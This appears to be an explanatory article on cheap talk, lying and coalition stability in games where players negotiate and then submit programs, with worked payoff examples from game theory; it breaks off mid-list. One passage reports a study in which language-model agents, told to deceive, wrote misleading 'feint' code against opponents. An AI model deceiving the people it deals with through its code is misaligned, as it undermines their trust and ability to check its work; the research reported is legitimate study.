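# Cheap talk and deception in coalitions whose members submit code and cannot bind one another

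## What is a game of talk followed by code?

In a game of talk followed by code, several people or organisations exchange messages, and then each submits a computer program that chooses on their behalf. The messages are not binding, so a participant can promise one program and submit another, and no court, referee or organiser will punish the switch. These games belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Research on them draws on the economics of cheap talk and the study of games whose players act through software. The central question is when such talk produces cooperation and when it only helps a liar find someone to exploit.

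Nash's theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) assumes that every participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. In what he called cooperative games, players may communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. In a game of talk followed by code, players can still communicate, but no umpire enforces their coalitions.

### Players, payoffs and the order of events

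A player is anyone who makes a choice in the game. A payoff is a number that measures how well a combination of all players' choices turns out for one player, and a self-interested player prefers a higher payoff for itself. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It can still be bad for every player. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose among their options at random.

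The game runs in four steps:

1. The players exchange messages, in public or in private.
2. Each player submits a program without seeing what the others submit.
3. The programs run and choose the moves.
4. The moves determine the payoffs, which go to the programs' authors.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) similarly treats ordinary conversation as a first stage of messages that don't directly affect payoffs, followed by a second stage of choices that do. The use of programs follows *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), in which each player writes a program in an agreed language and one computer runs them all. Some experiments repeat the process over several rounds. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, wrote the programs and rewrote them after seeing the results of each round.

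The secrecy in step 2 means that no author can see a rival's file before choosing their own. Whether the programs can inspect one another once they are running is a separate and important question.

The messages in step 1 are cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" communication. Sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. After any conversation, a player can still submit any program it could have submitted before. No outside enforcer can establish that a message was false and penalize the sender. Such talk can still have large effects. Farrell and Rabin point out that a message changes payoffs indirectly whenever a listener acts on it, and whether a listener should do so depends on what the sender would gain from being believed.

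In the formal theory, a coalition is any nonempty set of players. Ray uses this definition in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*. Under it, three players have seven possible coalitions, counting each player alone and all three together. In a game of talk followed by code, the word is used more narrowly for a group of players who say they will coordinate their choices for joint gain. Because players need only say this to be members, a coalition may include some who never meant to do their part. A player who benefits from the others' cooperation without contributing to it is free-riding.

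In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does. Each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open, and worst by being the only one to open. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which opening the disk is cooperation and keeping it closed is defection.

### Unreadable code, readable code and enforcement

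How much a promise is worth depends on what stands behind it, and there are three cases to keep apart.

**Programs that cannot read one another.** If two programs meet for a single move with no transparency, so that neither has any information about the other, a player who picks a program is effectively picking an action of the underlying game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Longer matches allow more elaborate programs because code can respond to an opponent's earlier moves, though it still cannot respond to the opponent's code.

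**Programs that can read one another.** Each program receives the others' source code as input before it moves. Tennenholtz's simplest example compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they differ. Two copies of it cooperate, but if one author submits a different program, the remaining copy defects. Such a pair is a program equilibrium, a set of mutually readable programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares this to a company that can read another company's bylaws. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) observes that traditional game theory concepts, including Nash equilibrium, were developed without this kind of mutual transparency in mind.

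Duclaux and Formenti's group also study partial transparency, where a program might be able to send its opponent test queries but not inspect its internals, or might have only the information that both come from the same family of AI models.

**Agreements that a mechanism enforces.** A binding agreement is one that an outside authority or mechanism, such as Nash's umpire, enforces against a party who wants to break it. In a contest between programs, the organiser could enforce agreements by refusing to run any file except the one its author had promised, or by deducting points for a substitution. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, divides research on coalitions by whether agreements are binding. In one approach, researchers treat a coalition as a degree of consensus with nothing binding behind it, and study which agreements the members' own strategies can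 sustain. In the other, which his book follows, they assume that an agreement will hold once made, whether through law, social sanctions or repeated dealings, and study which agreements the parties will reach.

With readable code, a player can still submit a treacherous program, and the other programs may or may not react well to it, whereas under enforcement the organiser blocks that program or penalises its use enough to deter it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a machine seems to keep the traitor from the reward. Tennenholtz notes, however, that the computer running the programs need not have any authority to carry out the strategies they select.

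A program binds the member who submits it. Duclaux and colleagues call such programs commitment devices and put company bylaws and government constitutions in the same class. Once A has submitted a program that always cooperates, A will cooperate, even if A learns a minute later that B has lied. But the commitment starts only at submission, after the talking has stopped, and it covers only A's own moves, because A cannot change B's program. At most, A can submit a conditional program, such as Tennenholtz's, that gives B a reason to submit matching code. B can still submit something else and accept that A's program will then defect. If the programs cannot read one another, A's program cannot base its move on B's code, so in a single-move match B loses nothing by breaking its word.

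### Three players, three matches

Suppose there are three players, A, B and C. Each plays the other two once, which makes three matches in all, and each match is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| Own move | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

The numbers are the traditional ones, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use them too. Let the programs be unable to read one another, and let each make the same move in both of its matches. Four kinds of result are then possible:

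| Who defects | Each defector's total | Each cooperator's total | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 6 | 18 |
| One player | 10 | 3 | 16 |
| Two players | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Everybody | 2 | – | 6 |

Each player gets 3 in each of its two matches if all three cooperate, and 1 in each if all three defect. If only C defects, C gets 5 in each match and finishes with 10, while A and B each get 3 from their match with each other and nothing from their match with C.

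Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating against an opponent who cooperates, and 1 point more against an opponent who defects. C therefore gains by defecting whatever A and B do. The gain is 4 points if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. The same holds for A and B, so universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although each player then gets a third of the points it would get if everyone cooperated. The gain from betrayal is largest when everyone else is honest, which is a problem for anyone trying to build a large coalition.

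Talk changes none of these figures. If the players care only about points, and know this of one another, each will defect whatever was said. Messages begin to matter when some player might act on them. In the table, a cooperator finishes with 3 if one other player also cooperates, which is better than the 2 each player gets when everyone defects, but with 0 if no one else cooperates. C can gain 4 points from each player it persuades to cooperate, by defecting and scoring 5 in that match instead of 1.

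A smaller coalition is possible if each program's move can depend on which player it faces. A and B can agree to cooperate with each other and defect against C. If C also defects, A and B get 4 each and C gets 2. This smaller pact is no safer, because breaking it would raise B's total to 6 and drop A's to 1.

### What a member can lie about

Farrell and Rabin distinguish talk about a speaker's intentions from talk about facts that only the speaker knows. Members of a coalition can lie about both.

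The simplest lie is about what the speaker will submit. C promises to cooperate, then submits a program that always defects. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Susan and Roberto, partners in a joint enterprise who each choose between high and low effort. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do, so she has the same motive to promise high effort whether or not she means it. They find the same motive in price-fixing, where a firm that proposes "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" to a competitor profits for at least one period if the competitor complies and it does not. A broken promise may have been sincere when C made it, since C can change its mind between the last message and the deadline, but A loses the same 3 points whether or not it was.

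A member can also lie about how many players have joined. Suppose A is willing to cooperate if at least one other player really will, and C tells A that B has already joined. If that is true, A can expect at least 3 points. If it is false and C defects too, A gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by refusing to join. With three players, A can ask B, although B's answer is also cheap talk. In a coalition of fifty, a member may have little evidence except the organiser's count.

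How a member can lie about its program depends on whether the programs can read one another. During the talk, C can circulate the full text of a cooperative program and then submit a different one. If the programs cannot read one another, the circulated text may be persuasive because it is precise, but it binds C no more than a spoken promise would. If they can, another program can detect the substitution by comparing the two texts, so a liar has to hide the betrayal in the code it submits, for instance behind misleading names or in a branch that looks harmless.

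Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested something close to this. They told some of their language-model agents to deceive when doing so would benefit them, including through the presentation or logic of their code. A second language model labeled a program a "feint" if it appeared designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Only the agents told to deceive produced feints often, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents. All of these games had two players, so the results don't show how well a feint would work inside a coalition, where one member's misreading could put the others at risk.

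Finally, a member can lie about the offers it has made to others. C can privately propose to A a pact against B, and to B a pact against A. If both believe it, A and B defect against each other and cooperate with C, who defects against both. C finishes with 10, and A and B with 1 each. C would also have scored 10 by betraying a coalition of all three, but the double offer widens its lead over the others from 7 points to 9, which matters in a contest where the prize goes to the highest score. Binding agreements would not entirely prevent such manoeuvres, because the bargaining happens before any agreement binds. Ray finds room for "subterfuge and sabotage" in negotiations even when every party is fully informed and every signed agreement will hold.

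## When can a message that costs nothing be believed?

Every game that begins with cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium, in which everyone ignores what the others say. Suppose C expects A to ignore all messages. C's words then don't affect C's payoff, so C may as well choose them at random. If C does so, the words carry no information about what C knows or plans, and A is right to ignore them. Neither can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This holds whatever the payoffs are, even in games where honest talk would help everyone.

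Farrell and Rabin give the example of a company, Rayco, that has to place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Sally's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally states her ability truthfully and Rayco acts on it, her average payoff is 1.5 and Rayco's is 2. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would get her a job she dislikes. In the babbling equilibrium, Rayco always assigns the undemanding job, which is its best choice when high and low ability are equally likely, and the average payoffs fall to 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for Rayco.

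Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language would not end up ignoring one another's messages. A listener normally starts from the literal meaning of a statement and then asks why the speaker would want them to believe it. Under this "rich-language assumption", listeners understand a message even if they don't believe it. In a variant of the example, Sally gets 2 from the demanding job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco has no reason to listen. Plain speaking can help coalition members who ignore one another only out of habit, but it gives them no reason to believe a speaker who would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

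### Promises

A player who announces a move can still make a different one, but she cannot change her ability after describing it. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two conditions to an announcement of a move. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to make the move once the listener believed the announcement. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when she means to make the move.

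In the easiest case, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station restaurant, and zero or less if they miss each other. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too. If she were planning to go anywhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because she would eat alone. Her announcement meets both conditions, so he has good reason to trust it.

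Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, give formal versions. Let *u*(*a*, *r*) be the speaker's payoff when the speaker plays *a* and the listener plays *r*, and let *R*(*a*) be the listener's best response to *a*. Then:

- The action *a* is self-committing if *u*(*a*, *R*(*a*)) > *u*(*a*′, *R*(*a*)) for every other action *a*′. This is the same as saying that *a* and *R*(*a*) form a Nash equilibrium in which the speaker would strictly lose by switching.
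- The game is self-signalling for the speaker if *u*(*a*, *R*(*a*)) > *u*(*a*, *r*) for every action *a* and every response *r* other than *R*(*a*). Whatever the speaker plans to do, it wants the listener to respond correctly to the truth.

The self-signalling condition applies to the whole game because the value of one statement depends on how the listener would interpret the others. Baliga and Morris acknowledge that this makes the condition very strong.

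"I will cooperate" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, so the speaker would break the promise even if the listener believed it. A speaker who plans to defect would also want the listener to believe the promise, since defecting scores 5 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The only self-committing announcement in this game is "I will defect", which does not help a coalition.

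That conclusion assumes the players care only about points. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they would rather cooperate when the other person does. Suppose each player loses the equivalent of *g* points, perhaps from guilt, when it defects against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − *g*, while cooperating is worth 3. If *g* is more than 2, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, and "I will cooperate" becomes self-committing. But a player who still plans to defect prefers a cooperative opponent as long as 5 − *g* is more than 1. So when *g* is between 2 and 4, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. Game theorists have argued about this combination since 1990.

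### The stag hunt

Robert Aumann started the argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), with a game in which two hunters choose separately what to hunt. Farrell and Rabin, who retell it, name them Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

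Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. The stag equilibrium is better for both, but hunting stag is riskier. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8.

Artemis promises to hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe the promise, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope doesn't. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information and cannot change what the hunters do.

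Baliga and Morris describe how such a lie might come about. Artemis may suspect that Calliope will ignore her and play safe. Her own best choice is then to hunt rabbits, but she loses nothing by promising to hunt stag in case Calliope believes her. Artemis would make the same promise if she trusted Calliope, so Calliope cannot tell from the promise whether she does.

Joseph Farrell took the opposite view in 1988, arguing that a self-committing message from one player is enough to get both players to hunt the stag (recounted in Ellingsen and Östling, 2009, *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*). Farrell and Rabin later accepted that Aumann's reasoning had force but still expected talk to help a good deal.

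If Artemis expects Calliope to trust her promise to hunt stag, she gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. She gains by breaking it only if she thinks the chance that Calliope will hunt stag is below 7/8. In the stag hunt, then, people lie to protect themselves in case they aren't believed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a liar gains most when the listener believes her, so recruiting a coalition is much more dangerous there.

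Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, suggests two reasons why Aumann's prediction might fail. Aumann assumes that the players' beliefs already centre on one equilibrium, although the problem is that they are uncertain about each other. He also limits them to a fixed list of announcements, when they could discuss the risk openly. Experimental results are mixed. Crawford cites several experiments in which promises to play stag often led both players to choose it, while Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, report results that support Aumann.

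Ellingsen and Östling explain the effect of talk by supposing that people reason only a few steps ahead. At level 0, an imaginary player picks an action at random, sticks to it and announces it truthfully. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. They also tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. The stag hunt then goes as follows when only one player speaks:

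1. A level-1 speaker thinks the listener equally likely to hunt either animal. Stag is worth 4.5 on average and rabbits 7.5, so the speaker announces rabbits and hunts them.
2. A level-1 listener takes every announcement at face value and answers stag with stag.
3. A level-2 speaker expects to face such a listener, so it announces stag and hunts it, for 9.

If both players reason at least two steps ahead, they end up hunting stag together, without either working out whether the message is self-signalling. This result depends on listeners initially presuming that messages are honest, which is an assumption about people that does not follow from the payoffs.

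Promises must be more reliable when the hunt needs more people. Suppose ten hunters face the same payoffs and the stag escapes unless all ten take part. Each hunter then needs to be more than 7/8 sure that the other nine will all keep their word. If the hunters are equally reliable and decide independently, each must keep their promise at least 98.5% of the time.

### Speakers who will defect whatever happens

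When everyone knows every payoff, the dispute between Aumann and Farrell is over whose account of credibility is more convincing. Baliga and Morris found that it becomes a question for ordinary equilibrium analysis once the listener is unsure of the speaker's payoffs. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Each receives 100 if both invest and nothing otherwise. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. A firm with a cost of 110 will never invest. Each firm also receives a spillover *x* whenever the other invests, whether or not it invests itself.

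Without talk, the second firm gains 10 by investing if the first does too, and loses 90 if it doesn't. At the given odds that is an average loss of at least 10, so nobody invests. Now let the first firm announce its cost:

- If *x* = −1, a high-cost firm is slightly worse off when the other invests. It admits its high cost, a low-cost firm truthfully reports a low one, and both invest whenever the cost is low.
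- If *x* = +1, a high-cost firm gains a point from the other's investment. It claims to have a low cost, the second firm can no longer tell the two apart, and nobody invests in any equilibrium.

Raising the spillover makes joint investment more attractive to both firms but removes their only way of arranging it. Baliga and Morris note that the spillover to the high-cost firm is the one that matters. More generally, they prove that a speaker can't convey any information if the listener has only two options and every type of speaker prefers the same one. With more options, some communication is possible, though it is very fragile.

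The high-cost firm corresponds to a coalition member who will free-ride whatever the others do, and so makes the same promises as an honest member. The listener can rely only on its prior estimate of how many members free-ride. In the investment game, the second firm needs to be more than 90% sure that its partner has a low cost. If 95% of partners had a low cost, both firms could invest without exchanging information. At 80%, they need the information but can't get it when the spillover is positive.

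A threat can sometimes change this. Suppose the price-fixing firms agree to restrict output until either cheats, and then to return to normal competition for good. If they care enough about the future, the proposal is self-committing, though a firm that intends to cheat would still make it. Farrell and Rabin add that the proposal could also be self-signalling if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never colluded. A firm planning to cheat would then want its rival to reject the proposal.

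### Agreeing on what to agree on

Members of a coalition may all intend to keep their word and still disagree about the plan. Suppose A and B have each drafted a program for both of them to submit. If they submit the same draft, its author gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they submit different drafts, both get nothing. This game is called the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Farrell's version concerned two firms thinking of entering a market with room for one.

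Here "I will use my draft" is both self-committing and self-signalling. The trouble is that A and B can both say it.

If the players cannot talk and nothing distinguishes their roles, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each uses its own draft with the same probability *p*. Using its own draft earns a player 2 points if the other gives way, or 2(1 − *p*) on average. Giving way earns 1 point if the other insists, or *p* on average. A player chooses at random only if these averages are equal, so *p* = 2/3 and each player expects 2/3 of a point. They end up with the same draft only four times in nine. A player that knew the other would insist would do better to accept the other's draft and get 1 point for certain.

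Now let each announce a choice at the same time before acting. Farrell assumes, in Ellingsen and Östling's summary, that if the announcements fit together the players do what they announced. If both insist or both give way, they fall back on the equilibrium without talk, worth 2/3. Let *q* be the probability that each announces its own draft:

- Insisting is worth (2/3)*q* + 2(1 − *q*).
- Giving way is worth *q* + (2/3)(1 − *q*).

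The two are equal when *q* = 4/5, and each player then expects 14/15. One round of free, non-binding announcements raises the expected payoff by 40% and the chance of using the same draft from 4/9 to 28/45, or about 62%.

A second round helps less. If a clash in the first round leads to another round worth 14/15 instead of straight to the fallback, the same calculation gives *q* = 16/17 in the first round and an expected payoff of 254/255. Players insist more often when they know they will get another chance. As rounds are added, the payoff approaches 1 but never exceeds it, and the chance of coordination approaches two-thirds. This fits Farrell's finding in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that even slight conflict prevents talk from achieving complete coordination. Farrell and Rabin also cite Rabin's 1994 result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player in every plausible equilibrium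 expects at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium, which here is 1. At worst, a player can give up and let the other choose.

The players would do better if only one of them spoke. In the sensible equilibrium described in Crawford's *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017), the speaker names its favourite outcome and the listener goes along, so the speaker always gets 2 and the listener 1. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989) reports that one-way talk also worked best in the laboratory. A coalition can therefore gain from letting one member choose the plan, even if the choice favours that member.

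The players could also simulate a coin toss by talking alone. Farrell and Rabin suggest that each player say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. They follow A's plan if the words match and B's if they differ. If each picks a word at random, neither can influence the odds. They always coordinate, and each expects a payoff of 1.5. This equilibrium beats any number of rounds of insisting. But Farrell and Rabin expect each side to argue for its own favourite, so they doubt that people would usually arrive at it.

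### Reports of private facts

Sally had no reason to lie in one case and always had a reason to lie in the other. A coalition's organiser is more likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose the organiser knows how much support the coalition has, a number *s* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A member who doesn't know *s* must choose a contribution *a*. The member wants *a* to equal *s* and loses (*a* − *s*)². The organiser wants slightly more, *s* + *b*, and loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)². Both know the bias *b*, which measures their conflict of interest.

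An exact and honest report cannot be part of an equilibrium. If the member took reports at face value, the organiser would overstate support by *b*. If the member discounted every report by some amount, the organiser would overstate it by that much more. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that vaguer honest reports can be part of an equilibrium. The organiser says only which of several intervals *s* lies in, such as "low", "middling" or "high". When there are few messages to choose from, even the smallest exaggeration may be too large to benefit the organiser.

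Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the intervals for these payoffs:

1. A member who knows only that *s* lies in a certain interval does best to choose its midpoint.
2. At the cut point *t* between two intervals, the organiser must be indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal contribution there, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.
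3. If the interval below the cut point has length *L* and the one above has length *M*, the midpoints are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2. The point halfway between them is *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.
4. The lengths of all *N* intervals must add up to 1, which makes the lowest one (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N* long. That is positive only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

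With *b* = 1/20, *N*(*N* − 1) must be less than 10. This allows at most three intervals, so the organiser can use at most three messages with different meanings. From lowest to highest, the intervals are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 long, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. The member responds with contributions of 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15.

An organiser whose true support is 0.10 would like a contribution of 0.15. Saying "low" produces about 0.07, which is too little, but saying "middling" produces 0.30, which overshoots by more, so the organiser tells the truth. The intervals widen towards the top because the organiser always wants to exaggerate upwards. Admitting low support goes against its interest, so the member can take the admission fairly precisely, whereas a claim of high support has to cover more than half of all cases.

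A larger bias increases the difference in length between neighbouring intervals, so fewer fit. There can be at most seven messages when *b* is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From *b* = 1/4 upwards, even two intervals won't fit, and only babbling remains. An organiser that wants much more than the facts justify would send a higher message unless it led to a far larger contribution, so the messages must be coarse to keep the organiser honest.

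Vagueness hurts the organiser as well. The formulas of Hasani Balyani and colleagues give these average losses for *b* = 1/20:

| Messages | Cut points | Member's contributions | Member's loss | Organiser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

If the organiser could bind itself to report *s* exactly, the member's loss would be zero and the organiser's only 0.0025. The organiser would do better than when it is free to exaggerate, because in equilibrium the member already allows for exaggeration. Actual speakers are often more truthful than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found this in four language models, and *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were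 truthful about 80% of the time in a Battle of the Sexes.

### Choosing among equilibria

All three rows of the table are equilibria, so choosing between them requires a further principle. Before the organiser learns *s*, both sides prefer the equilibrium with three messages, but once it knows *s* the organiser may prefer another. If support is 0.10, for example, the organiser wants a contribution of 0.15, and the 0.20 it would get with two messages is closer to that than the 0.07 it gets with three.

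Farrell and Rabin argue that players do not always share as much information as their incentives allow. In their example, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco can hire her for either task or as a manager who chooses for herself. If Rayco hires her for the right task, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If it picks the wrong one, she gets 1 and Rayco loses 2. If it makes her manager, both get 3. When Rayco has to guess, it would get only 1.5 on average by hiring her for a specific task, so it makes her manager. Sally therefore gets 3 by keeping quiet, instead of the 2 she would get if Rayco learned which task was right.

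An equilibrium in which she reveals everything still exists, but it requires Rayco to interpret every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin dismiss it because people who share a language would understand a refusal. They rejected babbling in Sally's original case for the same reason, so the rich-language assumption sometimes favours more communication and sometimes less.

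Such arguments are harder to apply when the conversation can continue. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, point out that several standard rules for discarding implausible equilibria no longer apply if the listener doesn't commit to hearing only one message. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, make further talk part of the criterion. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the players have talked and learned what they can, another chance to talk would not let them move together to an equilibrium that is better for some and worse for none. This criterion suits players who keep negotiating until they find something that benefits them all. It fits less well in a contest with a deadline, where someone has to send the last message.

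Even unlimited talk doesn't guarantee that the players reach any equilibrium of the game that follows. Crawford credits this result to Farrell and notes that one can avoid it only by assuming equilibrium in the whole game, including the conversation. In *Let's talk it over*, he re-examined Farrell's Battle of the Sexes using players who reason a few steps ahead, and concluded that their "agreements" need not reflect a full meeting of minds. Two members can agree on a plan while holding different views of why the other accepted it.

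Finding a good equilibrium can also be computationally hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies games with a finite number of possible facts and responses. Babbling is easy to find, but deciding whether any equilibrium gives the listener more than babbling does is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding the speaker's best equilibrium, or even closely approximating its value, is also NP-hard, though efficient methods exist when the listener has only two options or the number of possible facts is fixed. If the speaker could commit in advance to a rule for what to report, a simple linear program would find the best rule.

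## When does a coalition hold together without enforcement?

Members of a coalition can have reasons to leave it even if they believe one another. In a Nash equilibrium, no member gains by leaving alone, but members who can talk can also leave in groups. For example, A and B may agree in private to drop C, or half of a coalition of fifty may submit a different program from the one all fifty discussed.

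### Leaving in groups

Aumann introduced a test for this in 1959. A set of choices is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of players, from one player to all of them, can make every member better off by changing their choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same.

Many games have no strong Nash equilibrium. The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma has none because its only Nash equilibrium is universal defection, and all three players would gain by switching together to cooperation. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, object to rejecting universal defection for this reason. The players would not keep an agreement to cooperate, because each would gain by defecting from it.

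Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore count only those joint changes that would themselves hold. The test works upwards from small groups to large ones:

1. Any change by a single player is safe, because there is no smaller group inside it to undo it.
2. A change by a pair is safe if neither member would gain by changing again alone.
3. A change by three players is safe if no single member and no pair among them has a further safe change that benefits everyone making it.
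4. The same rule applies to groups of four, five and so on.

An agreement is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium if no group has a safe change that makes all its members better off.

Universal defection passes this test. If A and B alone switch to cooperation, each gets 3 instead of 2, even though C still defects. But A could then get 6 by returning to defection, so the pair's switch is not safe from defection. A switch by all three fails for the same reason. Moreno and Wooders prove more generally that if repeatedly ruling out options that are always worse than some other option leaves a single outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof.

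In the stag hunt, only the stag equilibrium is coalition-proof. If both hunters plan to hunt rabbits, both gain by switching to stag together, and neither would then switch back. This assumes that talk can get both hunters to switch at once, which Aumann doubted.

Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 will both choose heads, player 3 chooses tails, and then players 1 and 2 would gain by switching to tails together. If all three choose independently at random, their choices match only a quarter of the time, so players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. They could break even by both choosing heads.

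Players 1 and 2 can solve this by tossing a shared coin and both choosing the side that comes up. Player 3 can then only guess, everyone breaks even on average, and no group can do better. Moreno and Wooders therefore allow agreements to include shared random choices, although some games still have no coalition-proof agreement. The two players could toss the coin by talking, using the "odd" or "even" exchange described earlier, but player 3 must not overhear the result.

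### Deals with outsiders

The coalition-proof test allows further deviations only by members of the group that has just deviated. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, use the same restriction and picture it as a set of negotiating rooms. A group that leaves the main room can split into smaller rooms, but its members cannot make a deal with anyone they left behind, though real defectors usually can.

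Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example with three players:

| Stage | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 switch | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 3 responds | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original agreement is not coalition-proof, because players 1 and 2 both gain by switching together and neither would then gain by changing again alone. But player 3 gains by responding, and player 2 gains from the response, so players 2 and 3 can make a side deal that leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If player 1 foresees this, player 1 won't switch and the original agreement survives.

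Foresight can also lead players to break an agreement that looks safe. In another of Xue's examples, all three players get 2 and the agreement is a strong Nash equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 can switch to choices that still give them 2 each but leave player 3 with nothing. Player 3's best response raises its own payoff to 1 and gives the other two 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 therefore have a reason to switch only if they foresee that response. If player 1 had an extra option, available before player 3 responded, that gave it 4 and left player 2 with nothing, player 2 would refuse to make the initial switch.

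Xue's own definition evaluates a joint change by the final outcome of the whole chain of responses. Outsiders can respond only if they learn of the plan in time, as they might during an open negotiation. If two members secretly change their files just before the deadline, player 3 cannot respond, so the coalition-proof test fits this case better.

Deals with outsiders matter most when players are dividing a fixed prize. Suppose any two of three players can take 100 points and split them as they like, leaving the third with nothing. Each program names a partner and a split, and a pair gets the points only if their two programs match. The offers might go like this:

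| Latest deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to split equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C offers B 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A offers C 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| B offers A 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C offers B 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Both parties to each new deal do better than they did under the previous one. No division can end the bidding, because at least one player always gets something, which leaves the other two with less than 100 between them. Those two could both gain by splitting the full 100. Economists say such a game has an empty core, where the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for all its members.

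No division is coalition-proof either. When B and C replace the equal split between A and B, their move counts as safe under the test because neither can gain by abandoning the new deal on their own. A can then break that deal with an offer to C, but the test doesn't cover this offer because A was not part of the group that moved.

If agreements were binding, the first pair to sign would end the bidding. With cheap talk, B can accept two incompatible deals:

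1. A offers B an equal split, and B accepts.
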